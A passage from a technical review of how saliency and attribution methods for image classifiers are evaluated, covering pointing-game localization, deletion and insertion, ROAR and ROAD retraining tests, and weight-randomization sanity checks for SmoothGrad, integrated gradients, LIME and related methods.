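SmoothGrad keeps a clear lead. Integrated gradients score slightly higher than the plain gradient in the pointing game and almost the same on the other two measures. LIME again scores well in the pointing game (0.785), but its top-1,000 overlap of 0.523 is close to SmoothGrad's.

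The VOC test is harder than the ImageNet-S test. A photograph may contain objects of different classes, and the map for one class should leave out the others. The network also scores ImageNet's classes rather than VOC's, so the researchers matched each VOC class to one ImageNet class. For a horse, every map explains the score for "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. If the horse is gray, the network may give that class a low score, and it is less clear what a good map should highlight. Low scores on VOC are therefore weaker evidence against a method than low scores on ImageNet-S, but the methods are still compared on the same images and class scores.

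### The Antwerp comparison

Vandersmissen and Oramas ran the pointing game with boxes instead of outlines. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored 89.45% and integrated gradients 81.72%. The order is the same as on ImageNet-S, but both scores are higher and the gap is half as large.

The boxes account for some of the difference. A box around a bird on a branch also contains sky, leaves and part of the branch, and a top pixel on any of them counts as a hit. The treatment of signs may matter as well. The ImageNet-S test used absolute values, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class can be the top pixel. Vandersmissen and Oramas discarded negative scores, which rules this out. The difference could affect integrated gradients considerably because its maps contain both positive and negative scores.

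Methods that produce coarser maps scored highest. AdaSISE, which hides parts of the image using patterns taken from the network's own layers, scored 92.77%, and RISE scored 91.94%. Blurring did not give the gradient methods the same advantage, since it raised integrated gradients only to 82.12% and lowered SmoothGrad slightly, to 88.96%. On ImageNet-S, by contrast, averaging over cells raised SmoothGrad's score by 0.13 on all three networks. This is probably because a 256-pixel cell only has to touch the object to count as correct, whereas a blurred map is still scored on its single top pixel. Much of the gain from cells may therefore come from scoring a larger area rather than from a better map.

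Vandersmissen and Oramas also checked whether a map that scores a hit in the pointing game on an image also does well on that image by four other measures. To compute these, they altered the image according to the map and ran the classifier again. For SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, every correlation between these measures and the pointing game was between −0.14 and 0.09. They conclude that the pointing game is a poor measure of an explanation and advise against using it.

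The data support a narrower conclusion: finding the object is different from predicting the effect of altering the image. The low correlations don't show that the pointing game is the measure at fault, since the other measures also disagree with each other. Its yes-or-no score also distinguishes poorly between images when more than 80% of them are hits. And the correlations compare images within one method, so they provide little evidence about whether two measures would rank the methods in the same order.

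### Larger networks and small outlines

A larger network could have cleaner maps if its greater capacity let it learn features that match whole objects more closely. Cedro and Chlebus tested this with 11 models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million. They trained or fine-tuned each model three times on each of three two-class tasks. Two tasks used chest X-rays, one with outlined COVID-19 infections and the other with outlined pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung). The third used photographs of pets.

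The main measure is top-k overlap, where k is the number of pixels in the outline. A random map therefore scores about the fraction of the picture that the outline covers. The ranges below cover the 11 models.

| Images | Average area of the outline | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 0.247 to 0.296 | 0.201 to 0.235 |
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.320 to 0.367 | 0.328 to 0.358 |
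| Pneumothorax X-rays | 1.4% | 0.014 to 0.033 | 0.018 to 0.032 |

Larger networks did not reliably localize better. On the COVID-19 images, the plain gradient scored 0.283 with ResNet-18 and 0.286 with ResNet-101, which has almost four times as many parameters. Moving from the smaller vision transformer to the larger one lowered the gradient's score from 0.293 to 0.278 on the COVID-19 images and from 0.343 to 0.320 on pets. Pretraining on other images helped only in some cases, particularly for ResNet-50 on pets.

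On the COVID-19 X-rays, the plain gradient beat integrated gradients with all 11 models, by 0.046 to 0.082. On pets, the two methods never differed by more than 0.01. Integrated gradients therefore have no general localization advantage over the plain gradient, even though they did better in every comparison on ImageNet-S. Multiplying by the distance from the reference may explain their weaker results on X-rays. Lungs are mostly dark, and with a black reference, dark pixels receive low scores even if the network depends on them. Cedro and Chlebus did not test this explanation.

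They also measured whether positive scores fall inside the outline and negative scores outside it, and averaged the two fractions. Integrated gradients scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every model and dataset. If positive and negative scores are spread over the picture in the same way, with a fraction s of each inside the outline, the measure gives

(s + (1 − s)) / 2 = 0.5

whatever s is. A map can therefore concentrate nearly all its attribution on the object and still score 0.5. The result shows that the signs of individual pixels did not help to tell the outlined region from the rest of the picture. In FunnyBirds, signs were useful, but there Hesse and colleagues had added up the scores over whole body parts.

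The scores on pets are only slightly better than chance. A high score requires a map to cover the entire outlined area, so a low score could mean either that the map is noisy or that the network relies on only a small part of the animal. Suppose a network recognizes a dog by its muzzle, which covers 5% of the outlined area, and a map ranks exactly those pixels first. If the remaining pixels are in random order, the expected overlap is about 0.32, within the range that Cedro and Chlebus found.

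The same problem is more serious for the pneumothorax scores, which are close to zero even though the networks separated the two classes fairly well. Given a random X-ray with a pneumothorax and a random one without, the networks gave the first a higher score in 77 to 87% of cases. Cedro and Chlebus point out that the outlines are tiny, so a small displacement of the map can reduce the overlap to nothing. They also suggest that the networks may use cues outside the outlines, such as something that often appears on the X-rays of sick patients. A failure of the attribution methods would also fit the numbers. The localization score cannot distinguish between these explanations, although the difference matters a great deal to a hospital.

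### When the classifier uses the background

The main objection to all these tests is that evidence outside the object may be useful to a classifier. Water makes "boat" more likely, and a network trained on photographs will probably learn this. Suppose 60% of its score for "boat" comes from the boat and 40% from the water. A perfectly accurate map then has a share of 0.6 inside the outline. A map that marks only the boat has a share of 1, although it omits part of what the network used.

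Because of this difference, Vandersmissen and Oramas decided against using outlines made for image segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object. They argue that accurate localization does not imply an accurate explanation. Their example is fine-grained classification, such as telling apart similar species of bird, where the distinguishing feature may be a small part of the animal.

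In *Playing the Network Backward*, the new method's localization score varied widely with its settings, even though the classifier stayed the same. One setting, temperature, controls how strongly the backward pass concentrates on the most important connections. On ViT-B/16, raising it from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share inside the outline from 0.723 to 0.461. The maps at higher temperatures also marked parts of the surroundings that, according to the researchers, the network used. They warn that sharper maps may leave out such evidence. The share was 0.711 when they chose the settings by localization and 0.549 when they chose them by pixel-removal tests.

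A higher score is not always an improvement. If half the network's evidence comes from the background, a method whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has become less accurate. Tuning a method on outlines favors settings that produce this error. Tuning affected SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as well as the new method, although the first two had few settings to choose from.

The objection is less convincing as a defense of the plain gradient on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad explains the same network on the same photographs, yet its top pixel is on the object almost twice as often. The network's use of the background can't by itself account for such a large gap, but the two methods can also measure different things. The plain gradient may correctly describe the effect of minute changes to the image, even when those effects form an erratic pattern, whereas SmoothGrad averages over a wider neighborhood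 of similar images. The wider neighborhood is usually more useful for finding which region led the network to predict "dog", and the localization scores support SmoothGrad for that purpose.

For LIME, the objection applies mainly to the share. A low coefficient on a patch of grass may be sampling noise or a real contribution, but both count as errors when the map is scored against the outline. The tie rule is a separate problem because it benefits LIME whether or not the network uses the grass. Superpixels also follow edges in the image, so LIME's maps can resemble the object's outline independently of the classifier. In the same study's weight-randomization test, the maps kept most of their edge structure on two of the three networks.

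## Tests that remove pixels and measure the classifier again

To find out which regions a classifier's output depends on, an experimenter can cover the pixels that an attribution map scores highest, run the classifier again and record how far its output falls. If a network relies on the snow behind a wolf, a map that marks the snow does well in this test, even though the snow is outside the wolf's outline. The test's weakness is that a photograph with holes in it is an unusual input, and the ranking of the methods depends on what fills the holes, what shape they have and whether the network has trained on such images.

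### Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two best-known versions of the test. Deletion has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and note the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the N highest-scoring pixels to zero and run the classifier again.
3. Repeat with the next N pixels until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

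A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores N pixels at a time, highest scores first, so a large area is good. Pixel flipping is another name for deletion, though some versions measure only the first part of the curve.

The curves for the four-pixel classifier are short enough to check by hand. In the bright image, (1, 1, 0.5, 0), either pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Both tests in the table use black for a missing pixel and proceed one pixel at a time.

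| Order of the pixels | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

Both tests rank the last order lowest. Only deletion separates the first two, because the output falls only after both relevant pixels are removed, while inserting either one is enough to raise it. The two tests can therefore rate a map differently without either being wrong. The fill color matters even more. If white replaces the deleted pixels instead of black, deletion never changes the output, and every order gets an area of 1.

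Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for insertion and deletion because the fill itself can affect the classifier's output. Insertion starts from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges, because an oval region restored on a plain canvas may be classified as a balloon. Blurring works badly for deletion, since a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

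### Results for LIME

RISE is also the name of the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed. They compared it with LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding window that covers one square of the image at a time.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
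| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

LIME came second in every column, though in two of them it barely beat Grad-CAM. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's lower scores than RISE to its superpixels, but their table isn't enough to confirm this because the two methods also differed in other ways. RISE ran the classifier 8,000 times per image on ResNet-50 and 4,000 times on VGG16, while LIME ran it 1,000 times. RISE also hides pixels by fading them to zero, as the deletion test does. Han and colleagues found that methods do best when a test alters the input the way the method does, so deletion probably favors RISE here.

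*Playing the Network Backward* gives the most detailed comparison of LIME with the gradient methods. It reports two removal tests on the same ImageNet photographs and networks as its localization tests. The first, pixel flipping, removes about 523 pixels per step and measures the area under the score curve over roughly the first fifth of the pixels. The second, Selectivity, adds up each map's scores over squares 39 pixels wide and removes whole squares. Both tests use absolute scores, fill the holes with the image's average color and record the raw class score instead of the probability. Lower results are better, and they are comparable only within a column.

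| Method | Pixels: VGG-16 | Pixels: ResNet-50 | Pixels: ViT-B/16 | Squares: VGG-16 | Squares: ResNet-50 | Squares: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 8.08 | 6.47 | 5.03 | 6.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.17 | 7.02 | 5.77 | 4.43 | 5.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 5.83 | 7.93 | 6.44 | 4.95 | 5.71 |
| LIME | 12.62 | 5.99 | 7.68 | 5.79 | 4.76 | 5.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 6.15 | not tested | 5.64 | 4.34 | not tested |

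SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient in every column, as it did in the localization tests. Integrated gradients do worse than the plain gradient on VGG-16 when the test removes pixels. They beat it in the other columns, but only slightly, except on the vision transformer when the test removes squares. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation score better on the pixel test than all the methods in the table.

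LIME's ranking depends on whether the test removes single pixels or squares. With single pixels, LIME does clearly worse than the plain gradient on VGG-16 and about the same on ResNet-50. With squares, it beats the plain gradient on all three networks and scores almost the same as SmoothGrad on VGG-16.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

This reversal probably comes from how the removed pixels are arranged. A gradient map's highest-scoring pixels are scattered over the image, so the first step of pixel flipping removes hundreds of small spots and damages fine texture in many places. LIME's 80 superpixels have about 627 pixels each, so a typical step removes most of one solid patch. The class score may fall faster for the gradient map just because speckling disrupts the network's classification, even if LIME has found a more important region.

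Grad-CAM's results fit this explanation. Its maps are also coarse, and on ResNet-50 it has the worst score in the table for pixels and the best for squares. LIME's poor pixel-flipping scores are therefore weak evidence that it marks the wrong regions. The scores are also somewhat arbitrary, because all the pixels in a superpixel tie and the sorting routine determines their order.

Removing squares makes the damage similar for every method, but one square covers more area than two average superpixels, so the test doesn't measure any finer detail that a pixel-level map gets right. The squares also don't line up with LIME's segments, so a square that overlaps two of them gets a mixture of their scores.

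Removing segments is a second way to equalize the damage. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, cut each image into segments with SLIC and replaced them one by one in order of relevance. They measured the area above the curve, so a higher value is better.

| Method | Inception | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
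| LIME | 74.0 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Plain gradient | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 73.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| Average of the five maps other than LIME | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 86.6 | 76.7 |

Every method beat a random order. Rieger and Hansen report that LIME was the only one that failed to beat a Sobel edge detector. In their scores, however, LIME is ahead of guided backpropagation on Inception and ahead of the plain gradient on Xception. If those two methods beat the edge detector on those networks, LIME did too, which would limit its failure to the other three of the five networks.

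LIME trails the plain gradient by 8 to 10 points on the two ResNets and VGG19, which conflicts with the result for squares on ResNet-50, where LIME was ahead. The difference in methods may explain this, since one study removed fixed squares and the other removed SLIC segments, and Rieger and Hansen kept only positive scores. LIME's settings could also matter. If an experimenter scores only the few superpixels that LIME displays by default, all the others tie at zero, so the order of removal becomes arbitrary once those few are gone.

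The gradient methods' results agree better across the two studies. SmoothGrad again beats the plain gradient on every network, by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and integrated gradients again have no consistent advantage. Guided backpropagation varies the most, from the best single method on ResNet-50 to the worst on Inception. Averaging the maps of different methods does at least as well as the best single method on every network, which suggests that much of the error in each map is noise that the others don't share.

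### Retraining the network on damaged images

Every test so far compares a network's output on ordinary photographs with its output on images unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

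Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter first trains a network and computes an attribution map for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color. For each level, the experimenter trains a new network from random weights on the altered training images and tests it on the altered test images. If the removed pixels carried the information needed for classification, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, level and dataset, and compared every method with a random order and a Sobel edge filter.

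The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in percent, after the removal of the top 90% of pixels. Lower accuracy is better. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
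| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. The same was true on ImageNet, where accuracy after removal was 66.8% for the plain gradient, 70.4% for guided backpropagation and 68.2% for integrated gradients, compared with 63.5% for the random order. With 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation beat the random order on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, although Hooker and colleagues write that all three methods did worse than random at every level of removal.

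SmoothGrad made the plain gradient worse. After losing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest, the Food-101 images still supported an accuracy of 83.1%, only 1.4 points below the complete images. Yet two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy copy's gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. The two are nearly the same measure, because for a gradient g

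average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

and Hooker and colleagues observed that the first term on the right is often much smaller than the average of g².

### Signs and the SmoothGrad result

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, while the plain gradient map and most of the tests above use absolute values. Their result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against elaborate gradient methods that don't square their values. If four pixels have derivatives of 3, 1, −1 and −3, a signed ranking removes the 3 first and the −3 last, although the output is equally sensitive to both pixels. After 90% of the pixels have been removed, the remaining tenth have the most negative derivatives, and many of them may lie on the object.

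Similar reasoning plausibly explains SmoothGrad's failure. Averaging removes noise from both the negative and the positive extremes, so the pixels removed last would be even more informative than under the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues checked part of this by squaring the single maps, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients then did slightly better than random, with a gain of 8.4 points for guided backpropagation at 90% removal. Squaring therefore explains the "worse than random" result, but not the much larger gain of SmoothGrad-Squared.

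ROAR did not test a SmoothGrad map that averages the gradients first and then takes absolute values. *Playing the Network Backward* used SmoothGrad that way, and it beat the plain gradient throughout. The ROAR result is therefore good evidence against ranking pixels by the signed SmoothGrad average, but poor evidence against SmoothGrad as people usually display it. The evidence against integrated gradients is stronger, because neither the signed nor the squared version did much better than a random ranking, and the signed version did worse than the plain gradient on all three datasets when 90% of pixels were removed.

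### What a retrained network can reveal

ROAR also differs from deletion in that it tests a new network, not the one that the maps explain. If two regions carry the same information, the original network may rely on one of them, and a perfectly accurate map will mark that one. Once that region is removed, the new network learns to use the other, and the map appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation and measure several levels of removal, partly to find the point at which the last copy of the information disappears.

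Their demonstration on artificial data has the same problem in another form. Each data point has 16 numbers,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the class depends on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only four features carry the class. A second quantity, η, adds noise to all 16 features. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 "uninformative" features first, the worst possible order. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, and that of a retrained model didn't fall until the informative features began to go. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

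However, the 12 features are suppressor variables, like those in the tetromino images. They contain the noise that contaminates the other four features, and a fitted linear model uses them to subtract it, so the original model's output does depend on them. The retrained model doesn't need them because the four informative features are enough to separate z from η. ROAR therefore correctly shows where the data hold information on the class, while the test without retraining correctly shows what the original model uses. Faithfulness concerns what the model uses, but without retraining an experimenter can't tell whether the output changed because the model depends on the removed features or because the altered images are unlike its training data.

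### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining introduces another error, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a task has two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map marks the object, and the experimenter covers it with gray. A retrained network can then classify each image by the position of the gray patch alone. It reaches full accuracy, so the good map gets the worst possible ROAR score.

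Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third would offset the second, but it vanishes if the network can detect where the holes are, which is easy when they are filled with a constant color. The mask then adds no information to what is already in the damaged image.

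The leak is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. A clear silhouette of a horse is enough to recognize a horse, so high accuracy after removal may mean that a map traced the object well.

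Their correction, called ROAD for "remove and debias", makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbors each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbors are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. A network trained to detect replaced pixels did much worse with this method than when they were filled with a constant color.

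The new fill also makes retraining less necessary, because the images look more natural. For SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, removing the top 10% of pixels lowered the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.5% to 44.1% with a constant fill. With the neighbor fill, accuracy fell only to 67.7%, close to the 69.7% that a retrained network reached on the same images. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, which cuts the time for one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

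The choice of fill for the removed pixels changed the ranking of the variants of integrated gradients. When the most important pixels were removed first and the classifier was retrained, the order with a constant fill, from best to worst, was integrated gradients alone, the variance version, the squared version and SmoothGrad. With the neighbor fill, it was SmoothGrad, integrated gradients alone, the squared version and the variance version. SmoothGrad's move from last to first supports the suspicion that ROAR had penalized it unfairly. The big advantage of squaring did not appear with either fill, even though the constant-fill test was essentially ROAR. That advantage may depend on the larger photographs that Hooker and colleagues used.

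### The preference for smooth maps

The neighbor fill doesn't remove every effect of shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased toward blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which Grad-CAM did slightly better than the more detailed method that the paper introduces. The difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

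The likely cause is that neighboring pixels are nearly identical. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbors on CIFAR-10. A retrained network can therefore reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, whereas removing a solid patch removes those neighbors too. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have benefited from this, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

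Scattered holes disrupt the network's predictions, so a pixel-level map looks good when the test doesn't retrain the network. Retraining teaches the network to classify images despite the holes, and the same map then looks bad. By this reasoning, LIME's solid segments should do better in ROAR than in pixel flipping. Neither Hooker and colleagues nor Rong and colleagues tested LIME. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, since at 1,000 classifier runs per image, mapping ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take about 1.3 billion runs.

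### How far the measures agree

Rong and colleagues ranked eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation with each version of the test, then computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Some versions remove the least important pixels first, which is the reverse of insertion. With a good map, accuracy should then stay high for as long as possible.

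| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant fill, with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Constant fill and retraining, most or least important first | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Constant fill, no retraining, most or least important first | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Neighbor fill, with and without retraining | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Neighbor fill and retraining, most or least important first | 0.61 | 0.26 |
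| Neighbor fill, no retraining, most or least important first | 0.58 | −0.03 |

(In the comparisons with and without retraining, the most important pixels go first.)

The first row compares ROAR with ordinary pixel flipping. Their rankings of the methods are almost unrelated, so a method's success in one test is no reason to expect success in the other. The fourth row supports the claim, on both datasets, that the neighbor fill makes retraining unnecessary.

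The last row is less encouraging. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, ROAD ranks the methods similarly whether it removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. On Food-101, whose photographs are closer to what most people want explained, the agreement falls to nothing, lower than with the constant fill. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease and note that the curves there are so close together that tiny differences can reorder the methods. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method can be good at finding relevant pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. The four-pixel example supports this, since deletion and insertion disagreed there for a good reason, but it means a user has no single ranking to rely on.

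In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 measures, including six of faithfulness, to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random noise, a Sobel filter and a blob in the center of the picture. The methods included integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, but not LIME. They counted two measures as redundant if both put at least 95% of the pairs of methods in the same order. Among measures of the same family, only two pairs were redundant, one measuring how concentrated a map is and the other how much it changes when the image changes slightly. No two faithfulness measures were redundant. They also repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random fill, and the choice of fill significantly affected the scores.

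## Tests that randomize the classifier's weights

An edge detector can outline a dog without using any classifier, so its output is the same whichever network a user wants to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test for attribution methods that behave like this. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and computed another map for the same image. If the two maps look alike, the method can't be showing what the network learned. Such a map might still mark the dog, but it could not reveal that a classifier relies on snow to recognize wolves.

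### The original experiment

Adebayo and colleagues' main test, cascading randomization, started at the layer that outputs the class scores and moved toward the pixels, randomizing one more block of layers at each step. They ran it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another version, they randomized a single layer and left the rest intact. They tested the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, input×gradient and SmoothGrad, among others, but not LIME.

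Randomizing the weights changed the plain gradient map substantially. It hardly changed the guided backpropagation map on any network, however many layers were randomized. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a copy with random weights. This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation partly redraws the image.

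Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Each network reached over 95% accuracy on its training images by memorizing them, but did no better than chance on new ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps were very different from those of normally trained networks. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

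On Inception v3, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, and the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The multiplication by pixel values explains both results, because random weights change only the derivatives. With a black reference, black pixels score zero under any weights. Suppose a fraction q of the pixels are black and the two maps' scores for the other pixels are unrelated. The rank correlation between the absolute scores is then

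3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

If a digit is on a background that fills 80% of the picture, the rank correlation between the maps' absolute scores is 0.98, although the maps agree only on where the digit is. If the scores keep their signs, about half of the digit's pixels rank above the background and half below it, and the correlation is zero.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes the test if the scores keep their signs. That is a fair defense when signed scores are used, but many heatmaps show only absolute values. In those heatmaps, the bird would look nearly the same for a trained network and a partly random one.

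### Results from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* repeats the cascade on 565 ImageNet photographs and reports how similar the maps are once every convolutional and linear layer has random weights. The first of its two measures is the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which compares the order of the pixels in the two maps.

The second compares edges using a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a map into small cells and records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell. These gradients are changes in the map's own brightness, not derivatives of the classifier. Two maps' histograms are highly correlated if their edges run in the same directions in the same places, even if different regions are bright.

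| Method | Rank: VGG-16 | Rank: ResNet-50 | Rank: ViT-B/16 | Edges: VGG-16 | Edges: ResNet-50 | Edges: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 | 0.009 | 0.134 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.214 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.348 | 0.424 | 0.362 |
| LIME | 0.257 | constant map | 0.248 | 0.864 | constant map | 0.861 |
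| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | constant map | 0.131 | 0.868 | constant map | 0.867 |

The table has no row for guided backpropagation, so the evidence against it in this test is the older work.

After the weights are randomized, integrated gradients maps stay closer to the originals than plain gradient maps do on all three networks. Part of this similarity must come from multiplying by the pixel values, since the reference image was black and the measure ignored signs. A signed comparison might have brought the rank correlation close to zero, as one did in 2018.

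SmoothGrad is almost as sensitive to the weights as the plain gradient on ViT-B/16, but less so on the two convolutional networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that SmoothGrad passed the 2018 test, but that its map ended up as a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues show how random filters can produce edges. In a network with one small filter, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are on. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge. SmoothGrad may make this faint outline more visible by averaging away the noise around it.

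The networks were also only partly randomized. ResNet-50 kept its trained normalization layers, and the vision transformer kept several components, including part of its attention mechanism. Some of the remaining similarity could come from the parts that were kept.

### Why LIME's outlines survive

LIME's edge similarity of about 0.86 comes from the segmentation. The SLIC algorithm cuts the photograph into superpixels without using the classifier, so the borders in the map are the same before and after randomization. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of segmentation and has almost the same edge similarity, even though its rank correlation on VGG-16 is only 0.075. The edge measure therefore doesn't show whether LIME's high scores have moved from the dog to the sofa.

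The rank correlation is more informative, and LIME's is higher than KernelSHAP's on both networks where the comparison is possible. This may be because LIME, by default, hides each superpixel by filling it with its own average color, though the study did not test this explanation. Filling a patch of plain sky this way barely changes it, so its coefficient stays near zero whatever the weights are, while textured patches can get larger coefficients from both the trained and the randomized network.

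LIME's sampling noise, by contrast, makes its maps less similar. *SAM* (2020), a study of how settings affect attribution maps, found that LIME's maps often change with the random seed and the number of altered copies of the image. To measure the effect of the weights alone, an experimenter would also have to run LIME twice on the trained network and compare the two maps.

On the randomized ResNet-50, LIME's maps are constant. The network's output is the same whichever superpixels are visible, so the best linear model gives every superpixel a coefficient of zero. A correlation with a constant map is undefined, and *Playing the Network Backward* counts it as 0 by convention. The correlation of 0 therefore doesn't mean that LIME is more sensitive to the weights of ResNet-50 than to those of VGG-16. But a blank map is correct for a classifier whose output doesn't depend on any region, and it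 confirms that LIME's scores depend on the classifier even though the superpixel outlines don't.

A single LIME map of an untrained network reveals little. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), which adapts LIME to music by hiding instruments instead of superpixels, notes that LIME returns coefficients for any classifier, trained or not, and that these may look reasonable by accident. It therefore compares which instruments come out as most important over many predictions in trained and untrained networks.

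### Dependence on the task

A map can stay the same after the weights are randomized because the image contains only one thing to highlight. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network also responds to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 results may therefore reflect the choice of images more than a fault in guided backpropagation. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, since many show one centered object.

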